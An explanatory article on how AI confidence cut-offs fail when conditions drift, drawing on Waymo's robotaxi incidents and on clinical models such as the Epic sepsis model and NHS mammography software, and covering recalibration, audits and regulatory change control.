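If no person can take over, the system can continue operating within tighter limits. For example, a car might slow down and leave a larger gap when it starts to rain. But Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, points out that the existing gap can become unsafe as soon as conditions change. If a car's maximum braking falls from 8 to 4 metres per second squared, the distance it needs to stop from 100 km/h rises from about 48 metres to about 96. Fraunhofer's researchers calculate whether the car could still avoid a collision if the vehicle in front braked hard, and how long it would take to restore a safe gap. If either result is unacceptable, the car should perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over.

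Stopping has its own dangers. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from staff that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, observed that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

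Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. A team that can answer these requests when they arrive one by one may be overwhelmed when a single event triggers hundreds. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. This should reduce the backlog of requests, but it also leaves more decisions in unusual conditions to the software.

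### Flooded roads and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept it into a creek, according to The Next Web. Detection had worked, but on faster roads the software could slow down for a flood without stopping.

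The same day, Waymo narrowed the cars' scope by adding weather restrictions and changing their maps to keep them off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles, and was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

The narrower scope was not enough. Later in May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the weather service had issued a flash flood advisory. One passenger told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that her taxi tried to pull over and got stuck in a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Waymo said its weather monitoring uses other inputs besides official alerts, but did not answer a question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main, which no weather rule would anticipate. The company paused its service in five cities.

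A weather rule can keep most cars away from floods, but a car that still encounters a flood has to recognise the water and stop somewhere dry.

In other incidents, recognition itself failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also written by Waymo, lists six events in April in which the company's cars did not recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix and drove into freeway construction zones. These closures were planned, so a rule based on the road authority's schedule might have kept the cars out even if they missed the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo reports that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

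Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of events and later announced a recall, but the problem returned. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions", after three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101. Waymo said that there were no collisions or injuries at that site, and that it had temporarily restricted freeway driving in other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance.

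## What happens to a fixed cut-off when conditions change

A flooded road is unusual, so a detector has some chance of flagging it. Other changes, usually called drift, are harder to notice because each case still looks ordinary. For example, when a hospital's patients get older or a disease becomes rarer, a cut-off of 0.90 can let through more errors than it did in testing, even though the software is the same.

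### Three kinds of drift

Drift can affect the inputs, the base rate, or the relation between an input and its right answer.

| What changes | Coverage | Selective error rate | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | Can rise, fall or stay the same | Usually rises | Usually worsens |
| The base rate | Often changes a little | May hardly move, while the balance between misses and false alarms shifts | Scores for the condition become too high if it gets rarer, and too low if it gets commoner |
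| The relation between input and right answer | Stays the same | Usually rises | Worsens |

Real confidence scores are right only on average, so they can lose their calibration when the mix of inputs changes, even if nothing else does. A score that was exactly right for every image would stay calibrated. In the earlier example of two scanners, outputs scored 0.95 were right 96% of the time on the main scanner and 86% on the old one, or 95% overall. If the old scanner later takes half of the images instead of a tenth, the average falls to 91%. The error rate at that score nearly doubles, from 5% to 9%, although the hospital has used both scanners for years and coverage may be the same as before.

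When the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the model still receives the same inputs and gives the same scores, so the change does not affect coverage. To detect it, somebody has to compare the model's outputs with what happened to the patients.

*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (2026) gives examples of two kinds of change. New laboratory instruments can shift the values a model receives, and new treatment guidelines can alter how those values relate to outcomes. In practice, a single change can do both. If a new instrument reads 10% too high, the model's inputs change, and so does what a given reading indicates about the patient.

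### When a condition becomes rarer

A change in the base rate is the easiest kind to calculate. Suppose a hospital calibrated its lung model when 10% of patients had a collapsed lung, and the figure is now 2%. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the image = odds before the image × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more often such an image comes from a patient with the condition than from one without it.

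| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Odds before the image | 1/9 | 1/49 |
| Likelihood ratio | 81 | 81 |
| Odds after the image | 9 | 1.65 |
| Probability of a collapsed lung | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The model still gives this image a score of 0.90, but only 62% of such patients now have a collapsed lung.

The calculation assumes that the likelihood ratio stays at 81, which requires that patients with the condition and patients without it each look the same as before. That assumption would be wrong if the base rate fell because ambulances now take the severe cases to another hospital, since the remaining collapses would be smaller and harder to see.

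If the assumption holds, the hospital can correct the scores simply by multiplying the odds behind each one by 9/49, which is the same as subtracting about 1.7 from the log-odds. It can instead leave the scores alone and raise the cut-off for an alarm from 0.90 to 0.98. A hospital that left the scores alone and had cleared patients below 0.002 could now clear them below about 0.011, because low scores overstate the risk too.

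Suppose next that the model decides 1,000 cases with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. At a base rate of 10%, it raises 90 true alarms and 45 false ones, so 67% of its alarms are right. At a base rate of 2%, it raises 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only 27% of its alarms are right. A hospital that tracked only the selective error rate would think the system had improved, because that rate falls slightly, from 5.5% to 5.1%, when there are fewer collapses to miss.

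The US Veterans Health Administration has seen a milder version of this with its Care Assessment Needs algorithm, which estimates which veterans will die or go into hospital within 90 days. Several of the agency's offices treat the top 10% as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) tracked the algorithm over five years, with about 5.5 million veterans in each year. The share of veterans who died or went into hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and the share of those flagged as high-risk who did so fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant an estimated 18,288 additional false positives.

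Most of the drop follows from the lower base rate, which alone would have brought the share down to about 15% at the first year's sensitivity and false positive rate. A rule that always flags the top 10% also still flags 10% when fewer people are at risk. Kolla and colleagues found 19 input variables that had shifted markedly, including office visits and hospital stays, but retraining the algorithm without them did not reduce the drift. They saw no significant drift before the pandemic period, so a check in 2018 would not have revealed a problem.

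### Calibration tends to fail before ranking

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known laboratory test, described in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained networks on clean photographs and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test set, using 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for photographs in ten categories.

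| Method | Median ECE over all distortions | ECE exceeded by the worst quarter |
|---|---:|---:|
| No recalibration | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling on clean images | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling still helped, but far less reliably than on clean images. On a second task, predicting clicks on advertisements, it made calibration worse. When the researchers randomly replaced some of the category codes, the median ECE was 0.113 with temperature scaling and 0.097 without. Averaging several networks was the most robust approach overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. On the advertising task, though, its ECE was no better than that of a single network. The networks are old and the distortions were artificial. The lasting finding is that good calibration on familiar data is weak evidence of good calibration after a shift.

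Hospital records show the same thing happening slowly. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) studied models that predict kidney injury during a hospital stay. The models learned from patients admitted to veterans' hospitals in 2003 and made predictions for patients up to 2012. According to the summary in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023), the models' ranking of patients by risk hardly changed. Throughout, they gave a patient who developed the injury a higher risk than one who did not about 75% of the time. But the injury became less common, falling from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%, and every type of model increasingly overestimated the risk.

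The same review includes a more extreme case, EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% in 2001 to 7.6% in 2011, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Patients were older and recorded as sicker, which raised the predictions, but surgery and anaesthesia had improved, so fewer patients with the same risk factors died. A rule that refused surgery above a predicted risk of 7% would have turned away a growing number of people who could have had it fairly safely. Again, the model's accuracy in ranking patients by risk showed no steady decline.

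Stable ranking helps an organisation that acts on the top 5% of scores, but it does little for one that uses a fixed probability as its cut-off. Drift is not inevitable, though. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) cites a study that found worsening performance over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns against reading this as the share of medical tools that will degrade.

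### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. At a cut-off of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the alerts were right, so staff had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model caught only 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics.

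Moving the cut-off, the usual remedy, could not have fixed this, because the model ranked patients too poorly for any cut-off to work well. A lower one would have caught more patients with sepsis but produced even more alerts. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model ranked them correctly 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of that gap to differences in what Epic and the Michigan team counted as a correct prediction. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. The problem was therefore more a mismatch that existed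 from the first day than drift over time. Its effect on a hospital is the same as that of drift, because the score does not predict what the hospital wants to know.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. In the 2026 test at four health systems, Wong and colleagues found that it beat the first version at every site and every cut-off. It ranked pairs of patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, against 65% to 84% for the original. If every score above the cut-off counted as an alert, staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduces the total but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

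The new version also cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases began in that hour without one. The study excluded these cases, so the accuracy figures do not cover them. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model, four years after its failure at Michigan was published.

### A cut-off from 2016 in the clinics of 2023

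A cut-off went out of date in a recent NHS trial of Google's mammography software, reported in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The researchers set the cut-offs using mammograms from around 2016. In late 2023 they connected the software to two London screening services, where it ran without affecting anyone's care.

| | AI recalls, old cut-off | First reader, same weeks | AI recalls, new cut-off | First reader, same weeks |
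|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

With the old cut-off, the software would have recalled two to three times as many women as the radiologists did, even though its ability to rank mammograms had not declined. Newer scanners were one likely cause, since in the older data the software had already recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. The radiologists had also become more selective since 2016.

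The team changed the cut-offs after about two weeks. It can take three years to learn whether screening missed a woman's cancer, so they relied on the recall rate, aiming for no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 narrowly met this target, but Service 2 missed it by a wide margin, perhaps because the mix of women varied a great deal from week to week.

Recall rates give a quick but limited guide, because any system can match a radiologist's recall rate by recalling fewer women, including some with cancer. The whole trial contained 73 cancers, too few to estimate precisely how many the new cut-offs would have missed.

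### Monitoring when outcomes arrive late

Most organisations are in this position, and have to combine signals that arrive at different speeds.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, alarm rate and spread of scores, for each site and device | The same day | Any change in what a given score means |
| An earlier stand-in for the outcome | Days or weeks | Changes that affect only the final outcome |
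| A second opinion on a random sample of accepted cases | Days or weeks | Errors that the reviewer also makes |
| The final outcome | Months or years | Harm that treatment prevented or caused |

The alarm rate can even give an estimate of the base rate. A model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity raises alarms for 13.5% of patients at a base rate of 10% and for 6.7% at a base rate of 2%. In general,

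base rate = (alarm rate − 0.05) ÷ 0.85,

where 0.05 is the false positive rate and 0.85 is the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. A hospital that sees its alarms halve can therefore work out that the condition has become rarer, without waiting for a single diagnosis.

But the formula gives the wrong answer if something else caused the fall. In the Swiss screening study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, one cut-off flagged 23.5% of mammograms from Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from Philips machines, although cancer was about equally common in both groups. The software gives lower scores to Philips images. If a clinic had replaced its Siemens machine with a Philips one and kept the same cut-off, it might have welcomed the lower workload, but it would have missed more cancers.

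*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests using an earlier outcome as a stand-in, such as checking a model of 30-day survival against survival at five days. A sudden change in how well the model predicts five-day survival is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the 30-day predictions are wrong. *Validation is not enough* (2026) found that calibration failed early after deployment, and recommends checking it regularly even when outcomes are partial or delayed. It also found that deterioration was more consistently associated with changes in workflow than with changes in the patient population. A hospital should therefore log changes to its referral rules and order forms, as well as track its patients' ages.

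### How the system's own decisions hide its errors

A hospital that files cleared X-rays unread learns the right answer for images the model flagged or declined to judge, but hardly ever for those it cleared. Suppose a new scanner makes the model confidently miss small collapses. Every figure on the hospital's dashboard can stay normal, because the declined images look the same as before, the alarms are just as accurate, and the missed patients return days later, perhaps to another hospital.

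Acting on an alarm also changes the outcome used to judge it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call this confounding by medical intervention. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a risk score of 0.6 and warns doctors about them. Without treatment, 60 would deteriorate, but doctors prevent 40 of those deteriorations. The records then contain 20 deteriorations in 100 alarms, so the score of 0.6 looks too high even though it was correct. If the hospital recalibrates the model on these records, 0.6 becomes 0.2. With an alarm cut-off of 0.3, the model will then stop warning doctors about the kind of patients they had been saving by acting on its alarms.

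Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. For example, a model predicts that a certain kind of patient will die despite treatment, so doctors withhold the treatment and the patient dies. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that such a model can harm patients and still rank them well by risk after deployment. It also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for deciding on treatment. If its predictions had improved treatment, outcomes would have changed and the original probabilities would no longer match them.

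Sepsis adds another complication because its standard definition depends on what doctors do. In the 2026 study, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts doctors to do both can therefore help make its own prediction count as correct, while a patient whose sepsis nobody treats never counts as a miss. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found no significant change in the recorded sepsis rate after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring.

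*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) proposes models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment, so that treating the patient no longer makes the prediction look false. These models ideally use data from randomised trials. Without such trials, researchers have to correct for the reasons doctors treated some patients and not others, and nobody can be sure the correction is complete.

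For cases that the AI clears, a random audit is simpler. The hospital has a radiologist read a random sample of them without knowing the AI's answer. The sample's error rate estimates the rate for all cleared cases, including the confident errors that no other signal would reveal.

Suppose a hospital clears 4,000 images a month and audits 5% of them, or 600 a quarter. If the usual miss rate is 1 in 400, the audit should find one or two misses a quarter. If drift raises the rate to 1 in 100, it should find about six. If the hospital investigates whenever an audit finds five or more misses in a quarter, it would have a false alarm in about 2% of normal quarters and would catch the change within the first quarter about 70% of the time. At $20 a reading, the audit costs $12,000 a quarter.

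That takes few resources but is slow. At 1 in 100, the hospital would miss 120 abnormal images in the quarter instead of 30. It can get results sooner by auditing more cases where it suspects problems, such as those from a new scanner, as long as it records each case's chance of selection and weights the results to match.

### Recalibrating on local data

An organisation can recalibrate its confidence scores once it knows they are inaccurate. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a routine in which the system calculates the expected calibration error (ECE) over a moving window of recent cases with known outcomes. If the ECE stays outside a preset tolerance, the hospital recalibrates the scores using local outcomes.

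That design uses isotonic regression, but the offset in Platt scaling is enough when only the base rate has changed. The result still has to be checked, and Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer group. At a base rate of 2%, that means 5,000 to 10,000 patients. The London mammography trial fell short of the rule even with more than 9,000 women.

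The timing of updates is also a compromise, because a short data window captures changes quickly but contains few cases, while a long one mixes old conditions with new. Davis and colleagues recommend updating when performance drifts rapidly rather than only at fixed annual or biannual intervals. An organisation should also find out why the calibration changed before recalibrating. Recalibration is the wrong response to a faulty scanner, and it does harm if outcomes have improved only because the alarms are working.

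### Conformal methods under drift

Standard conformal guarantees assume that future cases come from the same mix as the labelled ones. In Zhou and Wang's audit, certified cut-offs often failed on new groups because this assumption did not hold. Two families of methods relax the assumption.

Weighted methods count each labelled case in proportion to how much more common its kind has become. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled cases, 800 from an old scanner and 200 from a new one, and at the chosen cut-off the system acts wrongly on 4 of the 800 and 6 of the 200. That is 1.0% of all cases. If the new scanner now takes half of the images, each old-scanner case gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each new-scanner case a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimate becomes

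(4 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 1.75%,

so a hospital with a 1.5% limit would have to raise the cut-off. The weights also make the sample less informative, worth roughly 640 equally weighted cases instead of 1,000.

This version assumes that the right answer for a given image has not changed, so it does not cover a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. It also needs accurate weights, which are easy to get for two scanners but hard to get for a gradual change in thousands of image features. It cannot help with a scanner that has no labelled images, because it works by weighting those images.

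Adaptive methods make no assumption about how the cases change. They move the cut-off after every outcome:

new cut-off = old cut-off + γ × (error − target),

where "error" is 1 if the system acted and was wrong and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. With a target of 1% and γ = 0.01, every error raises the cut-off by 0.0099 and every other case lowers it by 0.0001. The two balance when one case in 100 is an error. If errors become more common, the cut-off climbs until they are rare again, provided that a high enough cut-off makes the system decline everything.

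The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A 1% average could mean an error rate of 0.5% for eleven months and 6.5% in the twelfth, or no errors for most patients and a very high rate for a small group. The method also needs prompt feedback on whether each accepted decision was right. That feedback is available for demand forecasts but not for X-rays that nobody reads, and in cancer screening it arrives years after the cut-off should have moved.

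*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) raises a different objection, that resetting a cut-off cannot help if the score measures the wrong kind of uncertainty.

### Raising the cut-off, narrowing the scope and withdrawing

Raising the cut-off is the fastest response, and an organisation can do it before it understands the problem. The system then decides fewer cases itself, so more go to reviewers. Raising the cut-off works only if higher scores still mean more reliable answers. Doku proves that a higher cut-off never lowers accuracy on the accepted cases if and only if the answers in each band of scores are no more accurate than the answers scoring above that band.

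Drift can break this condition. Suppose outputs scored 0.90 to 0.95 are right 95% of the time. Outputs scored above 0.95 used to be right 99% of the time, but a new scanner has led to confident errors and lowered their accuracy to 90%. If each band contains the same number of outputs, raising the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.95 now increases the selective error rate from 7.5% to 10%.

Doku observed something similar with film recommendations. The confidence score was the number of past ratings, and the test used ratings from a later period. Declining the least certain cases lowered accuracy as often as declining cases at random did. Somebody who rated 500 films ten years ago may have different tastes now, and the count doesn't reflect that. Scores based on recent activity or on disagreement among several models did better but did not remove the problem. Film recommendation is very different from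 medicine, but a hospital can run the same check by replotting its error-coverage curve on recent audited cases.

If the errors come from one identifiable source, narrowing the scope loses less coverage than raising the cut-off for everybody. The Swiss researchers first tried giving each mammography machine its own cut-off. On the Philips machines, the AI had missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists found, and with a separate cut-off it still missed 8. The researchers concluded that some machines may need the AI switched off. The rest of the programme could keep using it.

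Full withdrawal is the right response when nobody can find the source of the errors, or when the errors are too harmful to allow while people look for it. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that departments set warning and stop limits in advance, suspend the tool when safety is at risk, and retrain it only after finding the cause. A warning limit might be five misses in a quarterly audit, and a stop limit ten. Without limits set in advance, a hospital that has given its radiologists other work will find reasons to delay stopping the tool.

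*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* points out that automatically withdrawing a tool when its accuracy falls could hurt patients, because successful treatment can make a model look worse. This problem affects models that predict something doctors can prevent, such as sepsis or death, but hardly affects a model that reads X-rays, because treating a collapsed lung doesn't change whether the image showed one. For preventable outcomes, the better test is whether patients do better with the tool than without it. An organisation can find this out only by comparing the two, for instance by introducing the tool on different wards at different times.

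### Changes approved in advance

A hospital or manufacturer that finds a better cut-off may not be free to use it. If the cut-off is part of a medical device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally requires a new application, which can take months. The London team reset its cut-offs within weeks, but it did so in a study where the software's answers affected nobody.

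Predetermined change control plans, which the FDA can approve in advance, are meant to shorten that delay. The maker submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, and the expected benefits and risks. The approval covers only changes that follow the plan and keep the device's intended use.

A plan for a cut-off might allow any value between 0.90 and 0.98, require a test on at least 200 recent local patients with the condition, set a minimum sensitivity for each make of scanner, and specify when to return to the old value. The NHS mammography study names such plans among the rules that continuous monitoring will need. The plans suit changes the maker can foresee, such as a new base rate or a new scanner. If the drift has a cause the plan doesn't cover, the maker has to apply again. Until the change is approved, the hospital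 can use a cut-off it knows is wrong, restrict the device to the cases where it still works, or switch it off.
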